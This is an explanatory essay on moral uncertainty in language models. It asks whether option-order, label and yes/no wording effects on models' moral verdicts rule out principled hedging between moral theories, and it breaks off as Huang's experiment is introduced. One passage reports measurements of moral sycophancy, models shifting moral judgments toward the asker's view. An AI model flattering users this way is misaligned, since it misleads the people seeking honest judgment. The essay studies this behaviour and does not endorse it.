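# Do framing and option-order effects show that language models are not hedging between moral theories?

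## What is moral hedging, and how are a model's moral verdicts measured?

Moral hedging means choosing or advising in a way that gives weight to several moral theories because one is unsure which is right. Philosophers developed the idea for human decision-makers, but it now also comes up as a possible explanation for inconsistent moral advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's verdict is the course of action or moral judgment that its answer commits it to. The verdict can depend on which option the question lists first, how the options are labeled, or whether the question contains the word "approve" or "oppose". These changes are designed to leave the morally relevant facts of the case the same. If the verdict changes anyway, the model may be giving weight to several theories, or it may just be sensitive to layout and wording.

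### Acting when unsure which moral theory is right

Suppose a friend has just given a poor wedding speech and asks how it went. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will probably recommend a white lie, since the speech is over and the truth would only hurt. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they do good, may reply that lying to a friend is one of them. Someone can know every fact about the speech and the friend and still be unsure what to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 spread over the competing theories. Suppose this person's credences are 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology.

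The simplest rule is to follow the most credible theory. It recommends the lie, and the 0.4 has no effect, so this rule does not hedge. MacAskill and colleagues call it My Favorite Theory and reject it, partly because its advice depends on how one counts theories. In one case, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, so under the rule she should kill one person to save ten. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and she gives each 30% credence. The non-consequentialist view is now the theory she finds most credible, so under the rule she should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism still favour killing.

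The rule they defend as the default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. One multiplies each theory's figure by the credence in that theory, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. With some invented numbers for the speech:

| Option | Consequentialism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
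|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the white lie | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Give the blunt truth | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Praise only the parts that were good | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third option comes out best, although neither theory ranks it first. Without it, the blunt truth beats the lie, even though the balance of credence favors the lie, because more is at stake on the deontological view. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with the example of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug to treat a human patient and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to the human yields 50 units of human welfare, giving everything to the chimpanzee yields 100 units of chimpanzee welfare, and splitting the drug yields 49 units of each. The split is slightly wrong on both views, but its expected choiceworthiness is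 73.5, against 50 for either of the others, and choosing anything else seems reckless.

This arithmetic assumes that units of choiceworthiness can be compared across theories, which is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself.

One way around the problem is to combine the theories by voting or bargaining. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda method: an option gets one point from each theory for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by credence in the theory. In the speech case, the lie gets 1.2 points, the selective praise 1.0 and the blunt truth 0.8. The lie wins because a ranking leaves out how bad the lie is on the deontological view. In the bargaining version, imagined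 delegates for the theories trade concessions, each giving way where little is at stake according to their own theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a related idea to a learning agent, which has fixed credences over theories and follows a single compromise policy that aggregates their preferences.

A person could also choose at random, with probabilities that match their credences, telling the lie with probability 0.6 and the truth with probability 0.4. Over many cases each theory gets its share of the choices, but any single choice is left to chance and the sequence can look bizarre. MacAskill and colleagues raise this worry about a similar rule, which lets a person follow any theory tied for the highest credence. For example, John, who is split evenly between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view, could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and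 punish himself for it on Thursday.

Finally, one can abstain or defer, by declining to give a verdict, passing the question to someone better placed to answer it, or waiting until one knows more. In a footnote to Susan's case, she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self reporting the results of long moral reflection. Paying seems sensible, even though the money is wasted on either view taken alone. None of these rules uses the order in which the options are listed, though the lottery can give different answers on different days.

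Some philosophers think that moral uncertainty should not guide action. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is a wrong and argues that people who tried to avoid it would be moral fetishists. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, holds that if an act is required, you should do it however unsure you are. MacAskill and colleagues reply to the fetishism charge that a good agent can care both about acting rightly and about the things that make acts right. Whether language models do hedge is a separate, factual question, since a model might hedge whether or not it should.

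### Three things that people call hedging

In writing about language models, "hedging" often means cautious language. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. They scored how confident the explanations sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "definitely" and subtracting the count of words such as "perhaps" and "seems". They recorded the verdicts separately. When they retold a dilemma in the third person, the explanations became more confident on average, but the verdicts changed more often than under any other edit to the story.

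*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also measures tone and verdicts separately, in one model before and after reinforcement learning on moral arguments that the model scored itself. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from posts in which people describe their own conflicts, indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. On a different set of ambiguous scenarios, the share of verdicts that changed when the order of the two options was swapped fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. Moral sycophancy, which is shifting a moral judgment towards the view or interest of the person asking, hardly changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), so a model can become much blunter without judging more independently.

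Choosing a compromise is much closer to what the philosophers mean by moral hedging than using tentative language is. The selective praise and the split vial are compromises, and either can be recommended without the word "perhaps". But a model can choose a compromise only if the question allows one, and many tests offer just two options. On such a test, a model that maximises expected choiceworthiness would look perfectly decisive in each case.

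A model's verdicts can also vary between runs. If a model recommends the lie in six runs out of ten and the truth in the other four, the frequencies alone don't show whether it is choosing in proportion to credences of 0.6 and 0.4, or answering without using any moral theory and varying because of the way it generates text.

### Getting a verdict out of a model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampling procedure picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Near 0, the procedure almost always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigned. One prompt can therefore produce several verdicts, so a researcher has to decide whether to take a single reply, collect many, or examine the probabilities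 directly.

The most common format is forced choice. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models with scenarios that each offered two actions. 687 of the scenarios have an obvious answer (a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run him over), and 680 do not (a mother who is dying in pain asks for help to end her life). They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders, and sampled repeated replies at temperature 1. Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing a given action. They estimated it by counting sampled replies, because the companies behind several of the models did not disclose token probabilities.

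Averaging the action likelihood over the question forms gives the marginal action likelihood, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses. The average is useful but can mislead, because models that behave differently can get the same score. A model that picks the white lie half the time, whichever option comes first, has a marginal action likelihood of 0.5. So does a model that always picks the lie when it comes first and never when it comes second.

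Scherrer and colleagues therefore report two more numbers. One is the average entropy of the answers within a single question form, which measures how undecided the model is when the form stays fixed. The other is question-form consistency, which is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's answers and the pooled answers. With base-2 logarithms, the first imaginary model scores 1 on both measures and the second scores 0 on both, so only the first model is uncertain in the ordinary sense.

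Sampling is unnecessary where token probabilities are available. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and took the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. If a model gives 0.7 to the token for one violation and 0.3 to the token for the other, those are the choice probabilities. All five models ran with reasoning switched off. The paper acknowledges that the first token comes before any reasoning, and that models sometimes reach other conclusions when they elaborate before answering.

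In a yes/no question, a single "yes" token is a verdict, a particular word, and an option in a particular position, as Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. If the answer changes when "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?", any of the three may be responsible. Agree/disagree formats have a similar weakness. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs "They should" with "They should not" for the same action and concludes that an audit using only one of the two phrasings can misreport a model's moral stance.

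With a rating scale, the model doesn't give a binary answer but rates how acceptable each course of action is, say from 0 to 10. Free text removes the need for answer codes. Huang showed models a scenario and two courses of action, let them state a decision in their own words, and had separate judge models transcribe it. The judges found a commitment to one course in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the dilemma, with no instruction to judge, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The models and dilemmas differ, but the gap is probably due to Huang asking for a decision. Abstention rates therefore depend heavily on the question, and so does agreement on how to transcribe the replies. Huang's two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, while two human annotators sorting van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form advice into five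 categories of blame agreed on only 66.1%.

### Flips, noise and stance

The basic tool for studying presentation is the flip pair, Huang's term for two forms of one question that differ in a single presentation factor, such as which option comes first. Suppose a model picks the white lie with probability p+ = 0.9 when the lie comes first and p− = 0.4 when it comes second. Then p+ + p− − 1 = 0.3 estimates how far the model leans towards the lie once the effect of position cancels out, and p+ − p− = 0.5 is how much the probability of picking the lie rises when it comes first instead of second.

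The flip rate is a cruder measure. It is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two forms of the same case, so it doesn't show how far the probabilities moved. If the probability of one answer drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the other answer becomes likelier and the verdict flips, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 isn't counted. The flip rate also doesn't show why a verdict changed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which studies what happens when a user challenges an answer, notes that a single rate lumps together a model that corrects a mistake and one that gives in to the user. Because some verdicts would have changed without the user's line, the study compares every challenged reply with a matched control in which that line is deleted.

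That background rate, the noise floor, is how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their unaltered dilemmas three times each at temperature 0.4. The share of dilemmas on which the three verdicts were not all the same ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. These rates are high as estimates of the noise floor, because the study counts flips by comparing one new verdict with the model's usual one. When noise is low, some disagreement among three runs is roughly three times as likely as one run departing from the usual verdict. A very low noise floor doesn't show that verdicts will stay the same when the order changes, since a model at temperature 0 may give the same verdict every time on each form of a question and still flip between the two forms.

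The last quantity is stance, how far a model favours one course over the other in a given case, estimated across many equivalent question forms. Huang computes it from models' ratings of both courses in each of twenty dilemmas. The models gave these ratings under 24 conditions, which varied the scale, the direction of its anchors, the wording and whether the question was about the good or the bad end. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for one course from the average for the other. A model that rates the lie at 0.7 and the truth at 0.4 has a stance of +0.3 towards the lie, on a scale from −1 to +1. These stances correlate well with the decisions the same models state in free text (median correlation 0.87). Ratings are also sensitive to form, though less so. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 across the equivalent rating forms.

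## What would principled hedging predict when only the presentation changes?

None of the rules for acting under moral uncertainty takes layout as an input, so swapping the order of two options should not change the choice. One can see what each rule does respond to by changing a single input and working out the choice again.

### One case under every rule

Suppose someone has promised to keep a colleague's secret but could save a third person some trouble by revealing it. They can either act (reveal the secret) or refrain. Under theory A, only results matter, and acting has a value of +10. Under theory B, promises matter a great deal, and acting has a value of −30. Refraining has a value of 0 under both. The person has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B.

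The expected choiceworthiness of acting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6. Refraining scores 0, so a person who maximizes expected choiceworthiness refrains. If the promise were instead a casual "keep this to yourself for now", and theory B therefore scored acting at only −5, the expectation would be 6 − 2 = +4, and the person should act. The verdict flips when theory B's score for acting crosses −15.

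This change doesn't affect the results of most of the other rules. My Favorite Theory follows theory A in both versions. My Favorite Option, which MacAskill and colleagues define as choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, does the same, because acting is 60% likely to be permissible in either version. Under the Borda method, acting gets 0.6 points and refraining gets 0.4. A person who draws a theory at random in proportion to credence acts 60% of the time.

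Bargaining also gives 60%, which is more surprising. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as negotiators and use the Nash bargaining solution. It multiplies together what each theory gains compared with a fallback outcome, after raising each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. Let the fallback be the worst result for each theory, and let λ be the probability of acting. Theory A then gains 10λ and theory B gains 30(1 − λ), so the quantity to maximize is

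(10λ)^0.6 × (30(1 − λ))^0.4.

The product peaks at λ = 0.6. Replacing 30 with 5 makes the product smaller but doesn't move the peak, so with only two options and this fallback, the stakes don't affect the result.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates vote as if a lottery weighted by votes will choose the option, but the option with the most votes wins. In a single decision between two options, the delegates have nothing to trade, so if theory A has 60 delegates and theory B has 40, A's delegates outvote B's.

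The person could also defer to an adviser who can reveal which theory is right, then act if it is A and refrain if it is B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Without the adviser, the best expected value is 0 when the promise is solemn and 4 when it is casual. The advice therefore raises expected value by up to 6 units in the solemn version and 2 in the casual one. If asking lowered the value by 3 units, the person would defer only in the solemn version.

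| Rule | Solemn promise (B: −30) | Casual promise (B: −5) | Solemn promise, options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory or My Favorite Option | Act | Act | Act |
| Borda method | Act | Act | Act |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Refrain | Act | Refrain |
| Draw by credence | Act 60% of the time | Act 60% of the time | Act 60% of the time |
| Nash bargaining | Act 60% of the time | Act 60% of the time | Act 60% of the time |
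| Moral parliament | Act | Act | Act |
| Defer if advice costs 3 units | Defer | Act | Defer |

The rules disagree about the case, but the first and last columns of results are identical. This is because the rules take the available actions as an unordered set, as in the formal framework of *Accounting for Context* (2026). {Act, refrain} and {refrain, act} are the same set, so a rule can't return different answers for them.

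In a larger example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and spreads her credence over four moral views. She would choose the pie under My Favorite Theory, the linguine under My Favorite Option, and plausibly the curry under both expected choiceworthiness and the parliament. Listing the curry first on the menu would not change these choices either.

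Some rules, though, are sensitive to changes that look superficial, such as bundling questions together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or work on extinction risk. She is evenly split between two theories, and the decision with high stakes under one theory has low stakes under the other. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash solution has her flip a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, it follows each theory on the decision where that theory's stakes are higher, so she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk.

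Earlier cases can matter too. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of My Favorite Theory, as MacAskill and colleagues describe it, breaks ties between equally credible theories partly according to which one the person violated most recently. And with three or more options, a parliament that votes on two at a time can choose a different winner depending on which pair comes first. In a clean test, therefore, both forms offer the same two options, and each question covers one case and starts a new conversation.

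### What an average hides

Suppose two models each face the secret case many times in each order. The first model acts in 60% of runs whichever option comes first. The second acts in 90% of runs when acting comes first and 30% when it comes second. Both average 60% across the two orders, but only the first fits proportional hedging. If the second model were choosing a theory at random in proportion to its credences, its credence in theory A would have to be 0.9 when acting comes first and 0.3 when it comes second.

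Wasson and colleagues showed models their pairs of moral violations in both orders, which they describe as standard practice for reducing order-related confounds. This helps keep position bias out of a ranking of values, but a test for hedging requires examining the results for each order separately.

Averaging over cases can hide even more. If putting an option first makes the model choose it more often in half the cases and less often in the other half, the average shift may be zero even though order matters in every case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar problem for research on people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that experiments that show each wording to a different group can't, on their own, accurately estimate the size of moral framing effects.

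Flip rates mislead in the other direction, by making random variation look like an order effect. If the first model is asked twice, its verdicts will differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4, counted twice) whether the order changes or stays the same, so order adds no disagreement. The second model's verdicts differ in 66% of pairs with opposite orders and, on average, in 30% of pairs with the same order. The excess is always the square of the gap between the two probabilities, here (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, or 36 percentage points. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point of disagreement, and single replies can easily miss a real effect of that size.

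Repeated runs distinguish the two models much better. With 20 runs in each order, the first model's frequencies in the two orders will usually be within about 30 percentage points of each other, whereas the second model's true gap is 60 points.

If option order is part of how the second model randomizes, as a defender of the hedging reading could argue, then whoever writes the question controls the odds. The model does favor revealing the secret 60% of the time overall if users list each option first equally often. But someone who wants permission to reveal it can list that option first and raise the chance of getting it from 30% to 90%. Theory B's weight is then 10% or 70%, depending on the order, instead of the intended 40%.

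A more basic question is whether a hedger should randomize at all. If hedging makes verdicts vary between runs, it must involve some kind of lottery, since a model that maximized expected choiceworthiness would give the same answer every time (exact ties aside). The intuition behind proportional choice comes mostly from things that can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), for example, develop a bargaining approach that supports splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credences in the theories that recommend them. The choice to reveal a secret can't be split this way, so the nearest equivalent is to draw lots. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this is a good equivalent, because they don't think people who like to split a donation would generally be just as happy to flip a weighted coin and send the whole sum to one charity.

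They do consider one defense of randomizing. If a split is desirable across a population, each person can randomize and the population will end up close to the right split. But they prefer to settle the question for a single agent first. The defense seems stronger for a chatbot that answers the same question for thousands of people. Even then, the odds of each answer should be the same whether a person mentions telling first or second.

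### The argument by premises

Whether a change to a question is "morally irrelevant" can depend on which moral theory is right, which a hedger doesn't know. We can avoid this problem by using a weaker notion and calling a feature of a case theory-relevant if at least one moral theory in which the hedger has non-negligible credence gives weight to it. Whether the secret belongs to a friend or a stranger is theory-relevant because many deontologists think we owe more to our friends, even if an impartial utilitarian gives friendship no weight of its own.

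*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* takes four dimensions from moral psychology that shift people's judgments: how the outcome is framed, how emotionally salient the case is, how close the people involved are to each other, and how directly the agent acts. Closeness and directness clearly meet the criterion. Emotional salience is harder to classify. A more vivid description of an injury matters to a utilitarian if it implies a worse injury, but otherwise it is hard to find a moral theory under which it matters.

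The qualifier "non-negligible" is needed because one can invent a theory that gives weight to anything, such as one on which the first option listed is always right. A maximizer of expected choiceworthiness who gave this theory a credence of one in a million would have to follow it if it put more than about 6 million units at stake in the secret case. *Accounting for Context* calls an outcome fanatical when a theory with low credence has an outsized effect like this. Fanaticism is a problem for expected choiceworthiness, but nobody thinks it explains why language models prefer option A.

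With that definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. What a hedger chooses, or the odds with which it chooses, depends only on its credences and on the theory-relevant features of the case.
2. The order of the options and the labels on them are neither credences nor theory-relevant features.
3. Models' verdicts, or the odds of those verdicts, change when the order or the labels change.
4. So that part of the variability isn't hedging.

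The third premise is empirical. The second is about as safe as any in moral philosophy. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* gives order of presentation as an example of a factor that is clearly irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.

The conclusion covers only the variability that comes from order and labels. It doesn't follow that the model never hedges, because a model can hedge and also be biased by presentation. For example, a model might compute expected choiceworthiness correctly and then add 3 points to whichever option comes first. When the promise is solemn, acting scores −6, or −3 with the bonus, against 0 for refraining, so the model refrains in both orders. When the promise is casual, acting scores +4, which is higher than refraining's score even when refraining gets the bonus, so the model acts in both orders. But if acting scores −12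 under theory B, its expected choiceworthiness is +1.2, and the model acts if acting comes first (4.2 against 0) and refrains if it comes second (1.2 against 3).

This model hedges well in the first two cases but is biased in the third. Its credences explain why a solemn promise gets a different verdict from a casual one, but not why the verdict in the third case depends on the order of the options.

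A defender of the hedging reading has four main replies. The flips may be confined to close calls, where a trivial change is enough to alter the verdict. The model may have several consistent moral rankings and use a different one each time. A change of wording may carry information about the case. And people have the same weakness; *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* documents order effects even in professional philosophers. None of these replies denies the first premise outright, but there are two ways to attack it directly.

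### Can new wording be evidence about morality?

The first objection is that a change in wording may rationally change the credences themselves. If "reveal a secret" becomes "betray a confidence", a reasonable person might become more confident in theory B. Hedging would then change the verdict, even though the facts of the case are the same.

For option order this is very hard to believe, and an example helps to show why. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th decimal digit of π should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. MacAskill and colleagues use this example to show that one can be uncertain about something that is necessarily true or false and still reason about it with ordinary probabilities. But nobody should pay more for the bet because the ticket lists 7 before the other digits. If moral uncertainty works the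 same way, the order of the options shouldn't change anyone's credence in a moral theory either.

The second model's shift above would also require strong evidence. A credence of 0.9 in theory A means odds of 9 to 1, and a credence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, so the odds differ by a factor of 21. To justify that difference, seeing "act" before "refrain" rather than after it would have to be as informative as a fairly good medical test. Order could carry a little information if people tend to list the option they favor first, since someone else's opinion can be a reason to adjust one's own slightly. But a factor of 21 is far more than this could justify, particularly when an experimenter has assigned the order at random.

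A change of wording can justify a change of view, because a new description can remind a reasoner of a consideration it had overlooked. Someone who hadn't thought about trust might do so on reading the word "betray", and might reasonably move towards theory B. In the solemn version of the case, acting becomes the better choice at a credence of 0.75 in theory A, so a reasoner who starts at 0.6 needs its odds on theory A to double, from 3:2 to 3:1. A good argument could do that, but I doubt that a synonym could unless the reasoner had thought very little about the matter beforehand.

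One can test for this kind of learning by putting both descriptions in the same prompt and then swapping their order. Once a reasoner has seen both, it has all the considerations that either brings to mind, so its credences should settle. A model that had learned something from the wording should therefore give the same verdict in either order. If the verdict still follows whichever description came last, the wording was probably influencing the model without informing it.

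In *Accounting for Context*, credences can also change with contextual factors. A system might, for example, give deontology more weight in a courtroom than in a kitchen. This is consistent with the first premise, which says only that the choice depends on the credences and doesn't require them to be the same in every context. But both forms of a flip pair describe the same context, so even credences that vary with context should be equal in both.

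The premise therefore holds almost without qualification for changes to order and labels, but applying it to rewording requires first checking that the new wording adds no facts or arguments.

### Does particularism make order relevant?

The second attack comes from moral particularism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines this as the view that an action's moral status depends on how its morally relevant features combine in a particular context, not on moral principles. The main argument for it is holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the context.

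If context can do all this, option order may be part of the context. A particularist who says that no list of relevant features is complete can't rule order out in advance. Pointing out that order has never mattered so far isn't enough either, because holism, according to the encyclopedia, is a claim about what is possible for any consideration that is a reason.

The order in which options are presented can matter morally when it is part of the case being judged. A surgeon who describes an operation first and mentions the alternatives as an afterthought may be pressing a frightened patient into consent. If a model has to judge the surgeon, her ordering is theory-relevant because it is part of how she treated him. The order in which the experimenter prints "she acted wrongly" and "she did nothing wrong" below the story is not theory-relevant, because it is part of the question and has no bearing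 on how she treated the patient.

Particularists have no more reason than anyone else to let printing order affect a moral verdict. Both forms of the question are about the same act in the same context, so the act has the same configuration of features in each. If a model calls the surgeon's conduct wrong in one order and fine in the other, at least one of the answers is mistaken, on a particularist view as much as on a utilitarian one. Supervenience, the widely shared thesis that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference, is too weak to show this by itself, since a different printing order is a non-moral difference of a sort.

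A hedger can give some credence to particularism. In the framework of *Accounting for Context*, a theory only has to assign each action a number, and those numbers don't have to come from a short list of principles. A particularist could assign them case by case. The hedger's choices would then be hard to predict from general rules, but they still wouldn't depend on how the options were laid out.

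Particularism does cause trouble for tests that change a feature of the case and predict which way the verdict should move. Making a remark funnier can make it morally better or worse, depending on the case, and perhaps the same is true of making a promise more solemn. A researcher who runs such a test needs a reason to think that the feature has its usual moral effect in that case. Tests that change only order or labels don't need such a reason, because the verdict should stay the same.

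### What each test should show

Invariance tests, which change only the presentation, can't establish hedging by themselves, because a model that always refrains would pass every one of them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models list the same morally relevant features when a prompt also contains distractions such as irrelevant detail or unrelated conversation. It makes the same point about moral sensitivity, noting that a model producing generic, template-like content would score as perfectly invariant while showing no sensitivity. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed but seemed to affect the substance much less, so it also matters what one counts as a change. For hedging, it should be a change in the verdict.

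Responsiveness tests are also needed. They change a feature that matters to a theory and check that the verdict changes as it should. In the secret case, making the promise casual should move a maximizer of expected choiceworthiness from refraining to acting, but should leave a proportional hedger at 60%. The proportional hedger should move only when a theory's recommendation changes. If the colleague releases the person from the promise, theory B no longer objects to acting, and every rule should favor acting.

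Adding a compromise option separates the rules further. Suppose the person could drop a hint, which theory A values at +8 and theory B at −5. The expected choiceworthiness of hinting is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, better than refraining at 0 or acting at −6. The Nash solution also picks the hint. Drawing a theory at random by credence and following it never does, since neither theory ranks hinting first. So a model that chooses the hint in both option orders, and stops choosing it when it would reveal as much as telling, behaves much more like a hedger than a model that acts in six runs out of ten.

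The table gives the predictions for pure types. A "surface bias" model follows only position, label or answer word, and a "random noise" model gives answers that vary with fixed odds regardless of the case. Real models may well mix all three types.

| Test | Hedging | Surface bias | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Same verdict, or fixed odds under a lottery rule | Same verdict | Verdict varies |
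| Swap the order of two options | Same verdict or same odds | Verdict follows the position | Same odds; no more flips than on a rerun |
| Swap the labels | Same verdict or same odds | Verdict follows the label | Same odds; no more flips than on a rerun |
| Change "approve" to "oppose" | Answer word reverses, verdict stays | Answer word stays, verdict reverses | Same odds; no more flips than on a rerun |
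| Put two descriptions of the case in one prompt, then swap them | Same verdict or same odds | Verdict follows the first or last description | Same odds |
| Lower the stakes for one theory (−30 to −5) | Expected choiceworthiness: verdict moves. Draw by credence: odds stay at 60% | No change | No change |
| Remove one theory's objection | Verdict or odds move towards acting | No change | No change |
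| Add a compromise | Expected choiceworthiness and bargaining: chosen in any position. Draw by credence: never chosen | Chosen only in the favored position | Chosen at a fixed rate, whatever it offers |

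## How far do option order, answer labels and yes/no wording move verdicts?

Option order, answer labels and yes/no wording determine almost every verdict in some current models. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of a course of action and when asked whether it opposes it. Other models hardly shift on that test, but at least one of them has a large bias that the test can't detect. So the third premise of the argument above, that order and labels change verdicts, holds for many models, but the size and cause of the effect differ a lot between them.

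### Saying "no" to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, ran four studies of how models decide or advise in moral dilemmas. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some were collective action problems, in which self-interest competes with the greater good. In the others, the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, and on these the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than the people did.

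The second study reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. In an example from the news site 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, because the first "no" means staying and the second means helping. Most of the four models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) leaned towards "no" in this way, and the human participants did not.

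Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to each wording. It then helps the roommate in 20% of runs under the first and 80% under the second. None of the rules for hedging allows this, since both questions offer the same two actions.

The third study used dilemmas closer to everyday life. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, both biases stayed strong in the models, and again people did not show them. The fourth study compared models with and without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found that this training was probably the source of the biases. That alone doesn't count against hedging, because training could also teach a model to hedge. But this training seems to have produced a preference for a word, which does count against it.

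### Why omission bias is weaker evidence

Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The difference between an act and an omission therefore matters to some moral theories, and an agent that hedges between theories may respond to it.

Suppose a nurse could take a drug from one patient and use it to save several others. If the two theories have the same credences and values as in the secret case, taking the drug has an expected value of −6, so the nurse leaves it. Now suppose the drug is already on its way to the several patients, and the nurse could redirect it to the one. Letting the drug reach the several is still worth +10 to the consequentialist, compared with redirecting it. The deontologist might regret the one patient's death but consider allowing it much less wrong than taking the drug, and value it at, say, −2. The expected value of letting it through is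 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = +5.2, so the nurse again does nothing.

This nurse would show omission bias on a test that compared the two versions, although every step was principled. A model with a stronger omission bias than the average American may just have a higher credence in the distinction between doing and allowing. A hedger who gives that distinction some weight isn't responding to presentation, even if the distinction is a mistake, as most utilitarians think.

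Omission bias is also easy to confuse with a bias towards "no", because answering "no" to an ordinary question means choosing inaction. The model that answers "no" 80% of the time seems to strongly prefer inaction if a researcher only asks whether it would leave the meeting. Averaging over both wordings measures its actual preference for inaction, which is zero, since it helps the roommate half the time. The difference between the two wordings measures the effect of the answer word, and only that difference is evidence against hedging.

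### Labels in older models

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, revisited an experiment by Takemoto that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the model picks "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto had concluded that most models share some human preferences, such as sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer.

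When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the models' decisions changed, often to the opposite choice. Swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" between the two scenarios also shifted the measured preferences noticeably. These effects were hard to see in the totals. In their replication with Llama 2, the model gave a definite answer to about 80% of 50,000 cases, and those answers split 53% to 47% between the two labels.

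Oh and Demberg also found that attributes such as age were unevenly spread across the labels in the earlier experiment. Suppose the outcome that spares the young is "Case 1" in 60% of prompts. A model that always answers "Case 1" would then spare the young in 60% of prompts and the elderly in 40%, and an analyst would report a 20-point preference for the young even though the model had ignored age. After they balanced the attributes across the labels, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random.

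The same models did well, under all the prompt variations, on cases where no values conflict. Hedging between moral theories could explain why their choices are less settled in dilemmas than in these easy cases, but it doesn't explain why changing the type of label changes which group the car kills.

Oh and Demberg studied models of the Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so their results are weak evidence of how large label effects are now. Replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" also changes the word, the numeral and the brackets all at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

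### Taking a yes/no answer apart

Huang's experiment is the most useful here because it covers recent models and separates the possible causes. It uses 20 dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing someone, redistributing money and assisted dying. Nineteen are word-for-word copies of published vignettes that Cheung and colleagues had also used. In each dilemma, one option serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. Between June and August 2026, Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million requests. Every request started a new conversation at temperature 1.

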